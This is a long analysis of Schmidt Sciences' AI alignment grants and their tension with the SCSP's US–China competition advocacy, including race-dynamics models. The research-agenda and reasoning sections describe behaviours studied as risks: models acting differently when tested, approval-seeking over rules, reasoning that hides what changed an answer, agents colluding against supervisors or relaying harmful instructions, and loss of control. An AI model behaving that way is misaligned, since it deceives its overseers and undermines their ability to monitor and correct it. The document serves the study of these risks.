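In July 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) joined the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI. Other partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The partners planned to spend up to $20 million, with grants of up to $1.3 million per project, and to find venture capital for companies that make safety tools.

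OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the new total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the first 60 projects used all of it, they would receive £450,000 each on average. The real average is probably lower because the organisers planned another round that summer.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose the winners. About 7% of all applicants succeeded, compared with 59% of those on the shortlist.

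One of the winning projects is from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, which is building what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little "agency" as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. The system also tracks where its information came from, which should help it separate facts from opinions.

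The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on incentives. Economists have long studied how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not, and a company that uses an AI agent has a similar problem. Unlike a human employee, however, an agent has a memory that its developer can control. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to know whether making the agent forget selectively could improve its behaviour.

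Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Training can produce any of many models that score well, and developers cannot easily predict which one they will get. Silverstein helped develop a method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The project will test the method at a larger scale and see whether developers can use it to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

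Alignment funding is a small field, and some people in it both advise funders and receive grants. Bengio and Kolter sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and both have received money from Schmidt Sciences. Bengio's nonprofit then won one of the project's first 60 grants. The board advises on strategy while separate reviewers assess proposals, which reduces the conflict of interest but may not remove it.

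### What the 2026 agenda asks researchers to find out

In the research agenda for its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences compared frontier AI development to alchemy because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good behaviour will emerge. It argued that current alignment methods often change only a model's surface behaviour, which may fail in a new situation.

Training can go wrong when a developer rewards the wrong thing, but it can also go wrong when the reward is right, because several goals may fit that reward and the model may learn one that nobody wanted. The model can then look well behaved during training because the right and wrong goals lead to the same answers there.

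The agenda cautiously uses "goal" to mean whatever a system reliably steers toward across different situations. A model may plan toward an outcome, or it may have picked up habits that look like planning. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out when talking about goals helps predict what a model will do.

**Understanding and predicting misalignment.** The agenda's first aim is to explain why models still learn the wrong goals and to forecast when this will happen. This includes studying "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. It also includes studying whether dangerous abilities grow steadily or appear suddenly as models get larger.

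A suitable experiment might train customer service models of several sizes on cases in which the correct answer also pleases the customer, then test them on cases in which the two conflict, such as when a customer demands a refund that the rules forbid. The researchers would also ask each model separately what the rules say. A model that states the rule correctly but grants the refund has probably learned to seek approval, while one that misstates the rule may just have failed to learn it. Repeating the test at several points during training would show whether early results predict how the finished model behaves.

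**Better tests and lasting corrections.** The second aim addresses the problem that a safety test may not measure safety. A good test should measure what it claims to measure, predict how a model behaves in real use, and keep working after developers start training their models to pass it. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Schmidt Sciences also wants corrections that change what a model has learned as well as its output.

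For example, researchers could give ten models a laboratory test of honesty and then measure how often each one invents a source while helping real users. If the models with higher scores invent fewer sources, the test has some value. The researchers would then train the models to pass the test. If their scores rise but they invent as many sources as before, the test has stopped measuring honesty, and a company should not rely on it when deciding whether to release a model.

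**Supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors.** The third aim covers tasks that people cannot check directly, such as a long proof or a program with millions of lines. Schmidt Sciences wants to know whether weaker supervisors can control stronger systems by dividing a task into parts they can check, or by having two AI systems debate the answer. Most earlier work on these methods was theoretical, but researchers can now test them in practice because models have become good enough.

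A team could have a strong model write programs and hide a flaw in half of them, so that the researchers know the right answers. A weaker model would look for the flaws, first alone and then with the help of a written debate between two copies of the strong model. The team could repeat this with stronger and stronger models writing the programs and the same weaker model checking them, to find the point at which the checker no longer catches the flaws. The test would cover only the kinds of flaw the researchers thought of, a limitation the agenda lists as a separate research question.

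This part of the agenda also covers groups of AI agents. Agents might learn to collude against the people supervising them, or combine their skills to do something dangerous that none of them could do alone. A group could also produce a bad result that nobody intended, even if each agent behaves well individually.

### How Schmidt Sciences chooses projects

The 2026 call offered grants lasting one to three years at two levels, up to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million or more. A $5 million grant would equal half of the first round of AI Safety Science and be more than 13 times that round's average grant. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals at the higher level, but it set a higher bar for them and gave priority to those that were clearly the lead researcher's main work. It also preferred collaborations among several laboratories.

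Schmidt Sciences staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal on its fit with the agenda, scientific quality, likely effect on risk, feasibility, team skills and cost. Applicants must therefore give a plausible reason why success would make frontier AI less dangerous, which an ordinary science funder might not require.

Schmidt Sciences also told applicants why proposals commonly fail. Some have no central focus. Others offer a new test without showing that it measures what they claim, promise to "explore" a subject without naming the experiments, or don't explain what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. A plan to "build a benchmark for deception" would probably be rejected on these grounds. It would have a much better chance if it proposed to check whether a particular deception test predicts lying in a particular kind of work, and to drop the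 test if it doesn't.

Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, which are an institution's general expenses such as buildings and administration, at 10%. If the cap applies to the direct cost of research, a $1 million grant provides about $909,000 for research and $91,000 for the institution. American research universities have traditionally charged federal agencies much more, often over 50%. At 55%, the same grant would leave only $645,000 for research. The cap puts more of Schmidt's money into research, but the institution has to cover the rest of its general expenses from other sources, which may be harder for a small nonprofit than for Stanford.

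Applicants can ask for money to buy computing power or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. Schmidt Sciences also offers credits to use companies' frontier models and help from professional software engineers. University laboratories often lack these engineers, and without them a promising experiment can produce code that nobody else can use.

Applications closed on 17 May 2026, and applicants were due to hear the results that summer. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published a list of winners by early December, so it is too early to tell whether it found enough good projects at the higher level or how much it will spend in total.

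### The joint call on interacting agents

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents interact. Schmidt Sciences is a partner and manages the funding call. The other partners were the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Google's charitable arm also supported the call.

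Companies have mostly tested models one at a time, but they now sell agents that act without supervision and follow instructions from other agents. In an article reposted by The Living Library, Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, described this as a new class of risk. An agent that books travel, for example, might accept a harmful instruction from a hotel's agent and pass it on to the company's payment system. Each agent would have done what it was told, so testing them separately might not reveal the problem.

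The Google DeepMind paper "Distributional AGI Safety" was one inspiration for the call. According to Schmidt Sciences, it considers how very capable AI might emerge from a network of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. Developers who watched only for a single dangerous model could miss such a system. Responsibility would also be harder to assign, because the agents might belong to many companies.

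The grants are smaller than those in the main programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists two grant sizes, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, each for one or two years. The $10 million would cover about 33 projects at $300,000 or ten at $1 million. Universities and independent researchers could both apply, according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Applications closed in August.

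Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in the results, since Google had made agents a centrepiece of its developer conference a month before the call and would benefit from research that made customers more confident in them. But DeepMind also knows a great deal about how agents fail, and its partners have no agents to sell.

### Projects on how models reason

Several of the newer Schmidt grants fund research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps could help people supervise AI, since a monitor might notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. This only works if the steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

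Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon have a Schmidt Sciences grant to make models' explanations more trustworthy, according to Stanford's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. One common way to test an explanation is to put a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but gives some other reason, its explanation leaves out what actually changed the answer.

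Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study "motivated reasoning", as reported in Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). People reason this way when they accept weak evidence for a conclusion they like and reject strong evidence against it. Caliskan wants to find out when, why and how language models do something similar. A model with this fault could mislead a doctor or a judge by citing only true facts that fit its conclusion.

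Atlas Wang, at the University of Texas at Austin, is working on "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a model after training. A model may leave dangerous information out of its final answer but still include it in its reasoning, where a user might read it. According to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, his team wants to remove such material from both places.

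These projects could conflict. If developers train a model to keep certain content out of its reasoning, the model might learn to leave the content out while still using it. Its reasoning would then look safer but be less useful to a monitor. Wang's method would avoid this only if it removed the knowledge itself, and proving that is much harder than showing that the words have disappeared.

The universities' announcements describe what these researchers plan to do, and results will take time. The wider programme has begun to produce papers. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 report publications* includes work from Science of Trustworthy AI that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. Acceptance means reviewers thought the work was sound and interesting. It would be stronger evidence of success if a developer changed how it trains or tests its models because of a funded study.

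### China, defence and who may apply

The 2026 call and research agenda do not mention China, military uses of AI or an American lead. In both, the danger comes from the technology itself and could affect millions of users anywhere. Judged by its stated aims, the programme remains safety-first giving, as it was when it began in 2025.

Some of the other programmes are linked to security or national benefits, but only in general terms. Eric Schmidt said AI2050 supports people shaping a "more secure world", according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). When the Alignment Project began, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, hoped it would help AI deliver growth and high-skilled jobs. The AI Safety Fund's work on biological and cyber threats has obvious value for national defence, but it would also protect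 other countries.

AI2050 has also awarded a fellowship to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies the technological rivalry between the United States and China. Funding this research does not make AI2050 competition-first, since a scholar can study a rivalry without trying to help one side win.

The Trustworthy AI call was open to universities, national laboratories, research institutes and nonprofits anywhere in the world, and it encouraged teams from different countries to work together. Its eligibility rules list no excluded countries, so a Chinese university could apply in principle, although American sanctions and export controls might make it difficult to pay some institutions or give them access to advanced chips. American national laboratories that design nuclear weapons could also apply, but they would have to propose research on the risks of frontier AI.

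That list includes no companies, but some can get money through the joint funds. The AI Safety Fund's 11 recipients included Faculty AI, a British company developing automated tests for biological risks. Schmidt's own programme has mostly supported academics, including Bengio in Quebec, Andriushchenko in Tübingen and Yarin Gal in Oxford.

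## Whether the competition work and the safety work conflict

Schmidt's two kinds of AI giving would conflict if SCSP made the contest with China faster or more hostile, so that developers took fewer precautions. They would also conflict if SCSP helped defeat rules requiring developers to use what safety researchers discover. They would help each other if an American lead gave developers time to be careful. Which happens depends partly on how the money is organised and partly on how rivals behave in a race.

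### The two streams side by side

In the table, "safety funding" means Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, now called Science of Trustworthy AI, and the part of the AI2050 fellowships that deals with safety.

| | SCSP | Safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Strengthen America's long-term competitiveness | Understand, predict and control the risks of frontier AI so that people can use it safely |
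| Audience | US officials, members of Congress and companies | Researchers and, through them, AI developers |
| Spending in 2021 | $2.0 million in about three months | No known programme |
| Spending in 2024 | Not published; two senior staff earned $0.8 million | Not published; AI2050 announced up to $12 million over two years, partly for safety |
| Spending in 2025 | Not published | $10 million announced for 27 projects, with no yearly figure |
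| Who decides | Its chief executive from day to day; the Schmidts control the parent fund | Staff and outside reviewers choose projects; the Schmidts control the parent fund |
| Geographic reach | American policy, including work with allies | Researchers in any country |
| What counts as success | An American win by 2030, with no published measure | Research that plausibly reduces the risks of frontier AI |

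No year has published figures for both SCSP's spending and the safety funding. The Schmidts' Fund for Strategic Innovation reported SCSP's spending separately for 2021, before the safety funding began. The main safety programme began in 2025, and the latest tax return in ProPublica's database covers 2024. SCSP's 2021 spending rate, about $8 million a year, is close to the $10 million for the first safety projects, but SCSP has grown since then and the $10 million may cover several years. Together, the two amounts are less than 6% of the $313 million the Fund spent in 2024.

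Spending is also a poor guide to effect, because SCSP tries to influence government spending. If its advice changed how agencies spent 1% of the federal budget for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, it would have affected $33 million, more than three times the first round of safety grants. There is no public evidence that it did, but a small think tank could have more effect this way than a larger research programme.

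Neither side publishes a full account of its results. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* describes itself as a snapshot of selected work. It calls scientific discovery "a global public good", which is a different standard of success from keeping one country ahead.

### People and organisations on both sides

Eric Schmidt is the most important link between SCSP, which he chairs, and Schmidt Sciences, which he helped found. The Fund's 2024 return lists both Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, and SCSP's Michael Gable. The Fund's treasurer and secretaries serve the organisation that owns both, but none of the programme executives on the return has a job title at both.

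The Center for AI Safety is the clearest outside link between the competition work and the safety work. Schmidt Sciences announced the center's computing support for the safety grants. A month later, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, an argument about national power, with Schmidt.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are also connected to both the safety work and the competition work. All three have supported safety research alongside Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken part in SCSP's Expo, and SCSP has published Anthropic's figures on Chinese copying.

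These links give the two sides many chances to coordinate, but they do not show that anyone chose a safety grant to serve SCSP's aims or that safety researchers influenced SCSP's advice.

### A model of racing and safety

A simple mathematical model shows how a race could lower safety. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set it out in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has four main quantities:

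- **Ability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Spread of ability (μ)** shows how much skill matters. If μ is small, teams have similar abilities and one can easily win by cutting corners.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team dislikes losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

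Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams have both chosen safety level s, and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, x.

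1. Its chance of winning rises by about x/μ, because that is the chance that its rival was ahead by less than x.
2. Each extra win replaces a rival's win. The team's expected payoff goes from s × (1 − e) to s, a gain of s × e. The total benefit is therefore (x/μ) × s × e.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by x. The cost is x/2.
4. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the benefit equals the cost, which gives s × e/μ = 1/2, or **s = μ/(2e)**.

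Safety cannot exceed 1, so both teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least 2e. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for n teams, s = μ/(en) capped at 1, gives the same result when n is 2.

| Spread of ability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

Nobody can measure μ or e for real developers, so these figures are not forecasts. They show that more hostility can make a race more dangerous even if the technology and the teams' skills stay the same.

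If SCSP's race framing persuades Americans that a Chinese win would be a catastrophe, it raises enmity (e) and, in the model, lowers safety. SCSP could answer that its language only describes the danger, and that e is high because a world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be much worse. The model cannot settle that dispute, but it implies that even an accurate warning reduces safety if it makes developers hurry.

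### Why a lead could help, and why information could hurt

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. With μ and e both at 1, making every team's ability public raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. With e at 0.75, the chance rises from 33% to 56%. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. The finding is awkward for SCSP, which publishes comparisons of national technology and has long wanted the government to make its own.

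The same version of the model also supports the argument for an American lead. When abilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. A lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4. A policy that doubled the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.8, but if it also doubled enmity to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. In this model, SCSP's work makes the winner safer only if it increases the American lead proportionally more than it increases enmity.

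### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications. The teams choose their safety levels once, have equal enmity towards each other, and know either everything or nothing about a given team's ability. They cannot slow down later or make an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally. But a company might expect to survive an accident that ruined its competitor.

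The model also assumes that precautions only cause delay, although some safety work makes a product more useful. A business may pay more for an AI agent that follows instructions reliably. The teams in the model could also be companies instead of countries. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with Chinese developers, so less hostility towards China would not end the race.

Newer models let the competitors react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh consider two firms whose research increases the risk of a disaster that would end profits for both. Either firm can stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, neither continues past a certain point. If they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens.

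The model's outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a type that never stops, every outcome is a disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

These results concern a different kind of information from the Oxford finding, so they need not contradict it. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped. SCSP's comparisons mostly provide the first kind. An inspection system that showed whether China had paused a training run would provide the second, and could make American restraint easier.

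### The case that they conflict

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept the two assumptions that usually motivate such a race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that these assumptions imply three dangers.

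The first danger is war. If China expected American superintelligence to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the project's size would make that hard. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race with no time for caution.

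The second is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped human control. It would also probably have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, since rivals could otherwise keep up. That speed would leave researchers little time to develop new safety methods.

The third danger is inside the winning country. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which could make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 SCSP report that praises the Founding Fathers for dividing power among branches of government. They doubt this division could survive a secret, rushed project to build superintelligence.

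They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | Both get 10 | US gets 0, China gets 2 |
| **US races** | US gets 2, China gets 0 | Both get 1 |

Let q be the chance that China holds back. Holding back then gives the United States an expected payoff of 10q, while racing gives 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, holding back would be better only if q were more than 50%.

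Katzke and Futerman give another example of why trust is hard to build. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will go ahead, even though they know it could end in human extinction. An agreement with inspections would have to lower the chance of China building one to below 10% before restraint looked safer to them.

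*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, gives less reason to expect restraint. It models a race in which the players keep going however large the shared catastrophe might be, because a player that waits gives up the prize and may still suffer from its rival's accident. If this is right, fear of disaster alone will not stop the race, and an agreement would need to change what each side gains by going first.

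The argument against racing applies to only part of SCSP's work. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Chip factories, visas for skilled workers and faster government purchasing all fall under that broader aim. But SCSP's January 2025 memo on artificial general intelligence conflicts directly with safety, because it encouraged the kind of race that Katzke and Futerman describe.

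But China's leaders may not see the distinction. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a more dangerous model. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026), Michael Swaine describes a crisis simulation in which American players moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute to reassure China. The Chinese players thought the carrier was better placed to attack. Swaine argues that competition has become an end in itself for Washington and makes cooperation on AI less likely, though he says it has also strengthened deterrence.

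*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Both arguments depend on how China reacts, which is hard to test. China, whose AI plan is older than SCSP, would probably compete even if SCSP closed.

The competition work and the safety work could also conflict over regulation. Winters reported in 2022 that an SCSP blog post had attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". A think tank that discourages regulation could make safety research less useful, since a company might ignore a good safety test if no law required it. But one early blog post is limited evidence, and by 2023 SCSP was willing to consider a central AI authority.

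In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that competition puts companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. SCSP could support such tools without giving up its mission if they also applied to China, but it would find a purely American slowdown much harder to accept.

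### The case that they help each other

The main argument that the competition work and the safety work are compatible is that a leader with a large enough lead has time to be careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. The company thinks the policies it recommends could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

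Anthropic adds that Chinese developers have been less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. The government test is independent evidence that some Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but it does not show that American companies would use a longer lead to improve theirs.

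American AI companies might not use a lead over China to spend more time on safety, because they are also racing one another. If the United States is 12 months ahead of China but two American companies are only weeks apart, neither can pause for 12 months without losing its place. A national lead gives them time only if they agree to slow down or the government makes them. SCSP's position on regulation is therefore important to the argument that the competition work and the safety work are compatible. Schmidt's 2023 proposal to stop when a model reached a dangerous capability could have turned a lead into extra time for testing, while a general policy of moving faster would not.

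Safety research could help more directly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose AI becomes dangerous once its capabilities pass a safety threshold, which safety research steadily raises. Faster safety progress makes it more likely that the firms can sustain a safe pace, and the firm in front may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. But racing can be a stable outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

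A small change to the Oxford model shows how the two kinds of giving could offset each other. Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research, but suppose it reduces the delay from each precaution to a fraction, k, of what it was. The formula for two teams becomes s = μ/(2ke). With μ at 1, the numbers work out as follows:

| Situation | Enmity (e) | Cost of safety (k) | Safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
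| Starting point | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Race language raises enmity | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Safety research also makes precautions cheaper | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The values are invented, but they show that the safety money could do real good and still only repair damage from the competition work. It could also do more than that, because published methods can make precautions cheaper for every developer, including those with no connection to SCSP.

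Chinese companies, for example, can read what Schmidt Sciences grantees publish. That matters more if Schmidt is right that most countries will eventually use Chinese models, a prediction China Daily reported in October 2026. The safety of those models would then depend on whether Chinese developers adopted the grantees' methods. They may have growing reason to, since *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

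Open publication also has a drawback for anyone who cares only about an American lead, because it may help Chinese companies sell more reliable products. Schmidt Sciences funds the research anyway, which suggests that the safety programme has its own aims and is not just part of the competition work.

### Why one donor might pay for both

At least four explanations could account for the double giving. They are not mutually exclusive, and each predicts something that outsiders could look for.

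Schmidt may believe that the United States must both lead in AI and make it safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to setting out this view, since it treats competitiveness and protection from AI's dangers as parts of one plan. If he does believe this, SCSP's advice should include safety conditions, and both organisations should agree on when a race has become too dangerous to continue. Planning documents that covered both budgets would be strong evidence for this explanation. The conflicting advice of early 2025 is evidence against it, as is the lack of any published rule for choosing between speed and safety.

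A donor who is unsure whether China or an accident is the greater danger might hedge by paying to reduce both. Spending should then shift with the evidence. Safety funding might rise after a serious accident, for example, and SCSP's budget might rise if China moved ahead. Several years of separate accounts would show whether this happens, but the Fund has not published them. Hedging makes sense only if the two efforts do not cancel each other out. A donor who thought SCSP was making accidents more likely would have reason to change SCSP's work before spending more on safety.

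SCSP and Schmidt Sciences may have different people with different ideas, since many of SCSP's staff came from the commission and Schmidt Sciences relies on scientists. The separate executives listed in the 2024 tax return and the inconsistent advice both fit this explanation. Records showing that each organisation set its priorities without consulting the other would strengthen it. But separate staffs cannot explain why the Schmidts set up and kept funding both organisations. Eric Schmidt also takes part in both, so he at least knows what each is doing.

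Safety grants could make a donor with large AI investments look more responsible. Reputation would be a more likely motive if the grants followed bad publicity, avoided companies in which Schmidt had invested, or ended when public attention moved on. The timing so far is inconclusive. Critics were attacking Schmidt's conflicts of interest in 2022, the year AI2050 began, but the dedicated safety programme came three years later. Its technical selection rules and its support for Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype, suggest that it is more than publicity.

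The grants could help test the reputation explanation, because Schmidt owns part of Anthropic and a funded study that found a serious fault in Claude could hurt his investment. If his grantees published such findings and kept their funding, it would be hard to argue that the programme existed mainly to protect his interests. The reputation explanation would be much more convincing if Schmidt Sciences discouraged the work or stopped funding the researchers without a scientific reason.
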